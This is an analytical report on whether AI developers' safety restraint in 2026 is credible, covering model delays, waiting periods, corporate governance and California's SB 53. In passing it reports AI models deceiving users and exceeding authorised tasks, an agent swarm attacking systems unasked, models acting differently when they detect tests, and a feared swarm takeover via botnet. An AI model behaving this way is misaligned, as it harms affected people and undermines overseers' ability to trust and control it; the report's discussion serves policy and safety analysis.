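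OpenAI held back a model for a different reason. Reuters (2026) reported on September 28, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

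OpenAI could keep selling its existing Astra model until it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. It therefore went without its planned October upgrade for two to seven weeks, depending on the planned date. Customers knew that the release hadn't happened but couldn't see the tests.

A less cautious company would probably have held the model back too, because an agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. OpenAI had a further reason to be careful after the Hugging Face incident that summer, in which a swarm of its AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. A second incident could have done it more harm than a late upgrade. The decision shows that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, but it is weak evidence about what the company would do with a dangerous model that customers loved. OpenAI's admission that the model had failed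 is better evidence of honesty, since few companies like to tell buyers that their newest product deceives people.

### Six weeks or three days?

The Hugging Face incident was also one of two reasons Amodei (2026) gave in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for slowing down the whole industry. The other was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because companies were using it to build its successors. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

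Most of the essay proposed what companies and governments should do together. Anthropic committed to taking only one of the three steps on its own, which was to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a good argument for the policy, but it also means Anthropic gave up little by calling for it.

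The sequel, published on November 30, reported that Anthropic had already delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

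Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to twelve months. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese one.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a much smaller estimate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this is slightly too low, but even doubling it would give less than a week.

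Both claims can be true because Amodei was comparing Anthropic's position with that of its competitors, while Lifland was estimating when dangerous AI will arrive. Amodei's comparison matters for judging how much Anthropic gave up to send the signal, and Lifland's estimate matters for safety.

Suppose Anthropic and a rival both plan to release equally capable models in March. If Anthropic alone delays its release by six weeks, it loses customers to the rival until mid-April, but the rival still releases the same dangerous capability in March. If a law instead makes both companies stop all work on new capabilities for six weeks, neither loses ground to the other, and the capability arrives six weeks later. Delaying alone is better evidence of a company's priorities, even though it does less for safety than a shared delay.

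Anthropic also didn't stop its research. Its staff can keep finding better training methods during the delay and use them in January, so the eventual model may be better than one begun in November. This helps explain Lifland's small number, but it also slightly weakens Amodei's claim, because if Anthropic makes up most of the lost progress, it will probably win back some of the lost customers too.

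An earlier rough estimate put the cost of delaying a model at up to $5.4 billion a quarter. At that rate, a six-week delay would cost about $2.5 billion, less than 2% of the cash Anthropic held in June. The company also wouldn't lose the money until months from now, when the model would have gone on sale.

The forecast also doesn't measure everything Anthropic hopes to gain from the delay. If Anthropic uses the time to make its weights harder to steal or the model better behaved, the delay could reduce risk without postponing any capability. Nobody outside the company can yet tell how much of this Anthropic will achieve.

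### Was it really a delay?

Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay either, because Anthropic hadn't published a date for the training run and both the original schedule and the new one were private. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post, asked whether the company might simply have finished pretraining some models and moved its computers on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, somebody inside would probably expose it. That argument is reasonable for an outright lie, but it is weaker if the original date was only a hope, because an employee and a critic could then sincerely disagree about whether the change was a delay or a normal slip.

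Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. At the offering price of $83, the company was worth $1.5 trillion, so the rise added roughly $260 billion to its value, about a hundred times the estimated lost revenue. The shares had been unsteady, and Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that they had dipped below $83 the week before. Other news may also have moved the price, but investors clearly didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

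A signal can still be informative when the sender benefits from it. In Spence's example, the productive applicants study because they come out ahead by doing so. But a delay is less informative if a less cautious company would also have come out ahead by delaying, and here it probably would have. It could easily have afforded $2.5 billion, and it would have wanted to look responsible just before a new Congress took up AI regulation in January. The six-week delay is therefore weaker evidence of caution than the four-month wait for Mythos.

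Anthropic's second decision is easier for its customers to check. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. Anthropic had released new Claude models earlier in November, so the pause may do it little commercial harm at first. If the pause lasts until a rival is selling something clearly better, it will be a much more demanding test than the pretraining delay.

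### Two weeks after every model

Anthropic also adopted, "as an experiment", a rule that it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

The rule is meant to slow the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. Lifland estimated how much it would slow that loop if it applied throughout the takeoff, the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Gould and Bostock (2026) also estimated this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than any human.

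| Measure | Lifland's median estimates | Gould and Bostock's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | – |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | About 2 months later, and about 3.5–5 months later | Superintelligence 126 days later |

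The estimates aren't independent, because both come from the AI Futures Project's model of the takeoff. The six-week delay happens once, while the waiting period applies to every new model. The waiting period still adds less time than one might expect because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep using their current best model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals wouldn't provide the extra year or two he hoped for in September.

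Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes that Anthropic will lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude, and that all progress ceases during each wait. Even under these assumptions, the rule would delay that loss of control by only 84 days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

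The waiting period may do more for safety than the pretraining delay, but it may be a weaker signal because Anthropic can still sell the model, so the wait may cost little revenue. The company might also need much of the 14 days to test a new model before letting its researchers rely on it, in which case the rule would hardly delay research. The rule would slow the company much more if AI took over most of the research, since Anthropic could then lose two weeks of progress after every release.

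Compliance is also hard for outsiders to check. They would have to know which model a researcher used on the tenth day, and whether the work was meant to improve capabilities or safety, two aims that often overlap. Evaluators working inside the company could check some of this. Anthropic also called the rule an experiment, so it can end the rule without breaking a promise.

### What Anthropic had told its investors

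Five weeks before Amodei announced these measures, Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale. Mowshowitz took it to mean that, apart from admitting the evaluators, Anthropic would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own and thought the other measures would not work unless the whole industry took part. He also thought the company was understating its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. However, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company must balance investors' financial interests against its public benefit purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, so readers could not assume that Anthropic would always choose the more profitable course.

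If Mowshowitz read the prospectus correctly, the pretraining delay went further than investors had reason to expect. This counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company that is only managing its image usually promises more than it does. But the two positions are compatible if six weeks is too short to count as pacing the frontier. Amodei still wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "infeasible and undesirable", and he didn't offer to adopt the 60-day wait alone.

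The timing lowered the financial risk of announcing the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that the essay appeared less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Anthropic had already raised $81 billion in the completed offering. Investors who disliked the delay could sell their shares, but they couldn't take that money back from the company. Announcing the delay during the offering would have put more money at risk.

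Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives an economic reason to expect companies to hold back only a little on their own. In his model, a laboratory gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. Three racing laboratories get through the takeoff in 18 months, while a common rule on the share of resources going into research would stretch it to 69 months. The calibration is only illustrative, but the 51-month difference is far beyond anything in Anthropic's voluntary measures. By this reasoning, a company can care a lot about catastrophe and still refuse a long delay that its rivals won't join. Its refusal would therefore be poor evidence that it is indifferent, just as accepting a short delay would be poor evidence that it would accept a long one.

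### Are the warnings advertisements?

Anthropic usually explains its restraint by warning that its models are becoming dangerous. Amodei acknowledged in September that people accuse the company of hype and of regulatory capture. Those who allege hype think that warning a model is too good at hacking advertises its abilities to customers. Those who allege regulatory capture think the company wants to frighten governments into adopting rules that suit it and hold back competitors.

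The suspicion that developers delay or withhold models as advertising is most plausible for Mythos, because the feature that made it dangerous also made it impressive. OpenAI's statement about GPT-6.1 Astra was a poor advertisement because customers don't want a deceptive model. The pretraining delay concerned a model that didn't exist yet, so it could only have promoted the company.

Amodei openly hopes that Anthropic's reputation for safety will help its business. When somebody joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". On his account, commercial motives are how restraint is supposed to spread, so having one doesn't show that a developer's restraint is fake. But such motives also give developers more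 to gain from being believed, which attracts less sincere imitators. Mowshowitz worries about a smaller problem, that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic and so give other companies a false idea of how much it matters to recruits.

Rivals have their own reasons to distrust a warning. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, considers two laboratories that each have a private warning system. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because each would gain if the other slowed down, each suspects the other of exaggerating the risk. Each also waits for too high a risk before acting, for fear of losing its place. For example, two laboratories might be willing to act together at a 20% risk of disaster, but alone only at 50%. If one finds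 a 40% risk and the other, discounting that evidence, believes the risk is only 10%, neither acts.

Sharing only the most alarming results makes the distrust worse. Suppose a laboratory runs 20 tests on a model, and each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm if the model is safe. A safe model then has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Suppose each test would also detect a dangerous model 90% of the time, and a rival initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. If both sides had agreed on a single test beforehand and it raised an alarm, the rival should raise its estimate to 82%. If the laboratory ran all 20 and published only an alarming one, the rival should raise its estimate to just 28%.

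The race model also implies that rivals believe a warning most readily when they are close to being able to verify it themselves. This is a problem for a company that is far ahead, which may see a danger before anyone else can confirm it, and for the public, who can't verify the warning at all.

A believable warning can also speed up a rival. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) describes a laboratory that can warn defenders only once it has evidence others can verify, but that evidence also reveals its research progress. If the evidence points to a strong enough competitive threat, the rival sometimes makes its next investment sooner. Rewarding companies for issuing warnings then produces more warnings and makes each one more likely to speed up the rival. A narrower confidential channel can reduce the second effect. Anthropic gave this concern about rivals as its reason for redacting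 METR's October assessment.

These results make it unlikely that a company could slow its rivals just by warning them, since they would either disbelieve the warning or speed up. It would need a government to act on the warning, so the rules it asks for are better evidence of its motives than the warning is. Amodei's proposed rules would bind Anthropic as well. He also opposes broad federal limits on stricter state laws and wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that only wanted to burden its competitors would have little reason to ask for either of those. But limiting everyone's pace also helps whoever is in front stay there, and in November that was Anthropic, so its proposals can be sincere and still benefit it.

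### Restraint when more is at stake

Observers mostly want to know what a developer will do with models far more powerful than today's. Patell and Guest describe two difficulties in predicting future behavior from present restraint. They write about states, but both difficulties also apply to companies.

They call the first the power shift problem. A sum that looks large today may look trivial to somebody who expects AI to bring enormous wealth or power. Anthropic's $2.5 billion would be a serious sacrifice for most companies, but observers can learn little from it about what the company would do if waiting could mean losing its place in an economy transformed by AI. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post made a similar point. He didn't expect Amodei to fake a pause now, because Amodei would lose trust for a minor gain, but he was less sure about the last few months before superintelligence.

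The type shift problem is that a signal can be honest when sent but misleading a few years later, because new people have taken over or the same people want different things. Anthropic's delay in 2026 reflects the judgement of its current leaders under current pressures.

A third difficulty is verification, because a company that says it is holding back is asking people to believe that something isn't happening. Patell and Guest explain that a state would have to show both that its known AI systems lack a dangerous ability or tendency and that it has no secret systems. Proving the second might require tracking large amounts of computing power to rule out hidden data centers. Confirming Anthropic's delay would likewise require knowing what all its large computing clusters were used for between November and January, because an inspector who saw only the postponed project could miss another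 one under a different name.

Patell and Guest's strongest remedy, which they call a foreclosure guarantee, is to make the forbidden action difficult or impossible instead of just expensive. None of the 2026 delays came close to this. Anthropic could have started training on any day in December, and OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra at any time. A developer could move slightly closer to such a guarantee by giving an outside body control over part of the computing power it needs for a large training run. The developer would then have to ask that body before starting early, so someone outside the company would know about the request.

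They also think that several imperfect measures together may reassure an observer who is uncertain, even if no single one would convince somebody who expects the worst. Repetition helps because it provides new evidence as people and incentives change. If Anthropic keeps its 14-day rule after each new model and lets somebody outside confirm it, observers can see whether it still waits when its models are worth ten times as much, which they can't learn from a single delay in 2026.

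## Can corporate governance hold a developer to its commitments?

The leaders who announced Anthropic's six-week training delay also had the power to cancel it the next day. A promise is more credible if the people who would profit from breaking it don't have the power to do so. Corporate governance, the rules about who makes a company's decisions and who can replace those people, can take that power away from them.

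In an earlier example, keeping a promise cost a developer 36, because it lost 40 in revenue and valued the harm it avoided at only 4. A trustee who owns no shares and ignores the lost revenue would put the cost at −4, and would keep the promise even if nobody punished a breach. A trustee who counted a tenth of the lost revenue, perhaps because a poorer company can do less good, would put the cost at zero and still keep the promise. But to hold the developer to its promise, either trustee would have to hear about the decision in time, have the power to change it and be willing to use that power against people she works with.

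### What a public benefit corporation's directors must do

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic defines its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good.

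Such a developer differs most from an ordinary company when somebody offers to buy it. In April 2022, Elon Musk offered $54.20 a share for Twitter, 38% above the share price before he disclosed his stake. The board adopted a takeover defence, then accepted his offer within two weeks. When Musk tried to back out, Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says that even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong person to "police the public square", they would have breached their duties by refusing, because he had offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth.

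Gadinis may overstate how firmly the law bound Twitter's directors to accept Musk's offer. In 2011, a Delaware court let the directors of Airgas, an industrial gas company, keep blocking a cash offer that they considered too low. But Twitter's directors had advice that Musk's price was fair, and distrust of the buyer isn't a financial reason to refuse. The directors of an ordinary AI developer could face the same problem if a bidder offered a high price and planned to scrap the company's safety commitments.

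A public benefit corporation's directors have more freedom. Delaware's Court of Chancery issued its first decision on their duties in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. The case concerned MPower Financing, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Two investors had negotiated a deal that would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other shareholders complained that the directors hadn't properly checked whether they could get better terms elsewhere. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders, as Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. The court held that a public benefit corporation's directors must balance all three interests even when they sell control.

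The court dismissed the complaint under a safe harbour, a rule that protects directors who meet certain conditions. They need to make an informed and disinterested decision that is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The court took the last condition to mean only that they mustn't waste the company's assets. Simmerman and colleagues conclude that such boards should have significant protection and flexibility. (Their firm, Wilson Sonsini, appears on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus, so they aren't entirely neutral.)

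This flexibility protects directors equally whether they delay a model for safety reasons or release it. A board that has read the safety team's report and decides the benefits of release outweigh the risks will usually satisfy the law, even if most safety researchers would have decided differently.

Few people can challenge that decision in court. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million would buy about 24,100 shares, which a charity or a wealthy critic could afford. People a dangerous model might injure can't sue on this ground unless they own enough stock. A shareholder who did sue would have to overcome the safe harbour.

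Nearly two dozen Delaware public benefit corporations, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, trade on public markets or plan to do so soon, according to the law firm Weil. Those that listed before Anthropic were all much smaller, so there is little evidence of how the board of a public benefit corporation behaves when pursuing the public benefit would cost shareholders billions.

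### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic has five classes of stock, only one of which the public can buy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). This structure separates the right to share in profits from control over the company's decisions.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
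| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general shareholder matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The founders would keep their 50.1% of the vote even if they gave away 98% of their other shares, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing new stock. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, so a founder who votes on a safety question has a very large financial interest in the outcome. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but each would still have about $4 billion at stake after doing so.

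The founders lose control if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the Class F share. Their control also weakens if a majority of them can't agree on how to vote, because the Class F votes then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If three founders supported a director who favours long safety delays, three opposed her and one abstained, the Class A shareholders would decide the election. Public investors would therefore gain power when the founders were divided over safety, but only over the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that two charities have irrevocably given Dario Amodei the right to vote their shares. This might give him extra influence in a deadlock.

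The trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders normally decide who fills the other three seats. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees have no authority over the company's daily management or strategy. The trustees influence decisions about models mostly by choosing directors, who supervise the people making those decisions.

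Others can also overrule the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Shortly before the flotation, the blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such override in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was then private. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees lose their special voting stock if they leave for a competitor.

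Anthropic published the trust agreement with its prospectus, but outside shareholders will find it hard to enforce. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before suing and throughout the case. Even if only half of Anthropic's stock counted toward that total, 10% of that half would have been worth $75 billion at the offering valuation. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but they are mostly the parties whose conduct an outsider would want to challenge.

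Delaware's courts sometimes intervene when founders try to keep control. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that the Court of Chancery barred the internet company Cloudflare from reorganising its stock to preserve its co-founders' votes. The court found a reasonable chance that shareholders could prove the committee reviewing the plan had acted to appease the founders. Tian (2026) reports in *Cloudflare’s appeal won’t fix what’s broken in Delaware’s Chancery Court* that the judge has since sent his ruling to the state's Supreme Court. Anthropic is probably safer from such a challenge, because investors who bought shares in November knew the founders would outvote them, but it could face one if the founders later tried to extend their control.

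### A safety delay that would miss a revenue target

Suppose that in March 2027, Anthropic has finished a model and told large customers when to expect it. The safety team finds that the model sometimes hides what it is doing, so the team asks for 90 more days of testing. By an earlier rough estimate, waiting could cost up to $5.4 billion in revenue, and the company would miss its target for the quarter. According to Rijo, Google can also make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Anthropic has kept those targets secret, so suppose too that the delay puts some of that funding at risk.

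Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do with the model. If both want to hold it back, investors can do little to stop them, because they can't outvote the founders or remove the trust's directors, and the safe harbour would probably defeat a lawsuit. Investors would also struggle to claim surprise. Gadinis (2026) notes that the founders opened the prospectus with a letter about holding back an earlier model, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors".

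Suppose that Amodei wants to release the model and the Responsible Scaling Officer gives way. The board and the trust would have to approve the Risk Report if it relied heavily on the argument that other developers create the danger anyway, but not if management argued that the tests exaggerate the danger. Executives who expect resistance therefore have a reason to use the second argument.

The board could still step in, since directors can overrule or dismiss a chief executive. Some directors should hear about the dispute, because a safety and risk committee helps the board oversee Anthropic's models. If all four of the trust's directors wanted to wait, they would outvote the other three. But loops reported in early October that one of the four seats was empty and that the chief executive could break a tie. Under those rules, if the three remaining trust directors had wanted to wait and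 the other three hadn't, Amodei would have made the decision. Anthropic planned to rewrite its charter for the flotation, but the trust's directors can't form a majority on their own while one of their seats is vacant.

The trustees can't order a delay. They could replace the directors who favour release, if they agreed and found suitable people before the launch date. The founders could then ask employees to help them overrule the trust. Many employees own shares, so they would have a financial stake in the vote.

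Suppose an observer thinks that Anthropic's managers would want to break a safety commitment in half of cases like this. Suppose also that the trust's directors have an 80% chance of hearing about the problem in time, an 80% chance of agreeing with the safety team and a 50% chance of then standing up to the chief executive. The directors would stop 32% of attempted breaches, raising the commitment's credibility from 50% to 66%. That is a useful improvement, but most of the credibility still comes from the managers' own intentions.

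Sharma suggests that boards prepare for such disputes by estimating, before they approve a launch, how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customers and executives' pay. He would also require anyone who overrides a pause to record the reasons before the release. Anthropic already has enough cash for such a delay, so a record of who overrode whom would improve its credibility more than the estimate would, especially if the trustees received the record before the model went on sale.

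### OpenAI's board and the return of Sam Altman

In 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors could dismiss the chief executive themselves, which Anthropic's trustees cannot do. They dismissed Sam Altman on November 17. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest backer, which had offered them jobs. Many were loyal to Altman, and the directors had said very little about why they dismissed him. Employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was set to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

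OpenAI's directors always had the legal right to fire Altman, but if they had insisted on it, the laboratory might have lost its researchers.

The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman is weaker evidence than people often assume that commercial interests will defeat any safety board. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. The directors never asked employees to accept an expensive safety measure, and a board that delayed one model and published test results to justify the delay might have kept their support. The episode does show that employees and a large backer can together defeat a board with full legal authority. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and employees have a formal version of the power that Altman and his staff used informally.

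OpenAI later proposed changes that would have left its nonprofit mainly giving out grants, with little control over the business. It needed to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. In October 2025, it instead turned the business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, which was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns only 26% of the company but can appoint and remove all its directors.

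The attorneys general also won conditions on safety. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. That is stricter than the three-way balance Delaware law requires of Anthropic's directors. OpenAI made these promises to state officials, so it can't change them just by revising a web page.

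If OpenAI were considering the 90-day delay, its internal safety group would advise, and Altman or someone he designated would make the decision. On paper, OpenAI now has the stronger check, because its foundation's committee could stop the release directly after that decision, whereas Anthropic's trust would have to act through directors.

The committee's independence is harder to judge. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, as does Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined in September 2026 and observes the commercial board without a vote. Aprill adds that outsiders can't easily tell how well such a company is governed, because it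 doesn't have to publish much. The public might never find out if the committee asked for a delay and Altman talked it out of one.

### Does founder control protect a promise?

*Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (1988), by the economists Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers, contains the best argument for keeping control away from ordinary shareholders. Companies depend on many promises that no contract spells out. For example, employees learn skills that are useful only to one employer because they trust its managers to treat them well later. Once employees have those skills, shareholders could gain if the company broke the promise. The existing managers may feel bound to keep it, but a hostile bidder can replace them with people who don't.

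Suppose a developer's stock is worth 100 while the company keeps its safety commitments and 120 if it drops them. A bidder pays 110, drops the commitments and gains 10, and the old shareholders gain 10 as well. The takeover looks as though it has created 20 in value, but that money may only compensate for what others have lost. Employees who accepted lower pay to work for a careful company have lost what they were promised, and the public bears more risk. Shleifer and Summers argued that when Carl Icahn took over the airline TWA, wage cuts for its unions could account for the whole premium he paid. They also warned that people who expect such takeovers will stop relying on a company's promises in the first place. (Summers later joined OpenAI's board when Altman returned, and left it two years later.)

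Anthropic's founders can block a takeover bid because they control a majority of the general vote. The company planned their supervoting stock to help protect them from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. A researcher deciding whether to join Anthropic can therefore worry less that a new owner will scrap its safety policies.

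Founders who control a company can still break its commitments. Shleifer and Summers blamed new managers who felt no obligation to keep old promises, but existing managers can change their minds too. Nine months before it went public, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, with the founders in charge and no hostile bidder. Under founder control, a commitment is about as reliable as the founders' continuing wish to keep it. That may be very reliable, but outsiders still have to judge the founders' character, which governance should have made less necessary.

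Legal scholars have raised similar doubts about giving directors more discretion. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argued that directors whose pay and positions depend on shareholders have little reason to protect anyone else at shareholders' expense. Anthropic has partly addressed this dependence, since shareholders can't remove the trust's directors. Tallarita, whom Frazier interviewed in *Lawfare Daily* (2026), has since considered what would make Anthropic's safety commitments last when they conflict sharply with profit. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) argues more broadly that employees and major backers can pull an AI laboratory toward profit even if its formal structure favours its mission.

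Anthropic's backers have plenty of this informal power. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting stock, but they also sell Anthropic computing power and provide it with conditional funding. Ordinary shareholders have less influence. Before the flotation, Axios suggested that some investors might discount the stock because the company doesn't have to put them first, but they didn't discount it much, since the shares opened 34% above the offering price. A company that doesn't need to raise money can ignore a falling share price for a while, although the fall reduces the value of its employees' stock.

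The trustees are supposed to counterbalance this pressure. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which might preserve the company's mission or make the trustees less independent. Trustees now choose their successors and serve one-year terms.

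By late October, four of the trust's five seats were filled. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health charity, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former Federal Reserve chair, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. None of the four made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, was once a trustee and now sits on OpenAI's foundation board.

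For a trustee, resolve may matter more than technical expertise. Bernanke can ask why the safety team wanted 90 more days without knowing how to train a model, and he has made unpopular decisions under pressure from markets. But a trustee without technical knowledge will find it harder to judge management's answer. Anthropic could help by giving the trust its own technical staff, with the right to see test results before executives summarise them.

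Directors and trustees can't act on a problem they never hear about, however expert and determined they are. OpenAI's directors said in 2023 that Altman's lack of candour had made it harder for them to do their job. Gadinis considers monitoring the weakest part of Anthropic's arrangements, because insiders at a failing company usually know about the trouble long before anyone else. Anthropic has warned investors that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test, that its monitoring misses some uses, and that it may lose visibility into its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Even the executives might then not know that a safeguard had failed, leaving no one who could tell the trustees.

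## Can law and outside auditors make breaking a commitment costly?

Founders, trustees and directors can all decide to overlook a broken safety commitment, but they can't easily cancel a legal penalty, because prosecutors and shareholders who have lost money don't answer to them. Someone still has to discover the breach, though. In an earlier example, a 40% chance of losing 20 deterred a developer no more than a guaranteed loss of 8. Lawmakers can increase the penalty, and outside auditors can make it more likely that a breach is discovered.

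### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that took in more than $500 million in the previous year and have used, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. Because the training threshold is based on computing power rather than ability, the law can miss a dangerous model that a company trained efficiently enough to stay below it. A state department must recommend any changes to these definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that.

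Each of these developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model helped someone build a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. The framework must explain how the developer sets its danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its model weights.

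Since January 2026, state law has required developers to "comply with" their statutory frameworks, which makes a previously voluntary statement a legal duty. In 2025, a developer that ignored its own policy risked mainly its reputation.

If the developer makes a material change to its framework, SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It therefore can't quietly delete a rule, as Google did with its list of weapons uses, although the law doesn't require the justification to be a good one. The developer also doesn't have to give advance notice, so it could apparently loosen a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is stricter about timing and requires the company to publish a change by the day it takes effect.

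The developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day it releases the model. The report must summarise the risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part in them. Google's commitments had no such deadline when it reported late on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and whether the developer follows its framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time. The law has no such exemption for failing to follow the framework.

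Employees who work on these risks can report a serious danger or a violation to the state's Attorney General, and the developer may not punish them or use a contract to silence them. These protections matter because outsiders learned only from people who knew the team that OpenAI had not provided the computing power it pledged.

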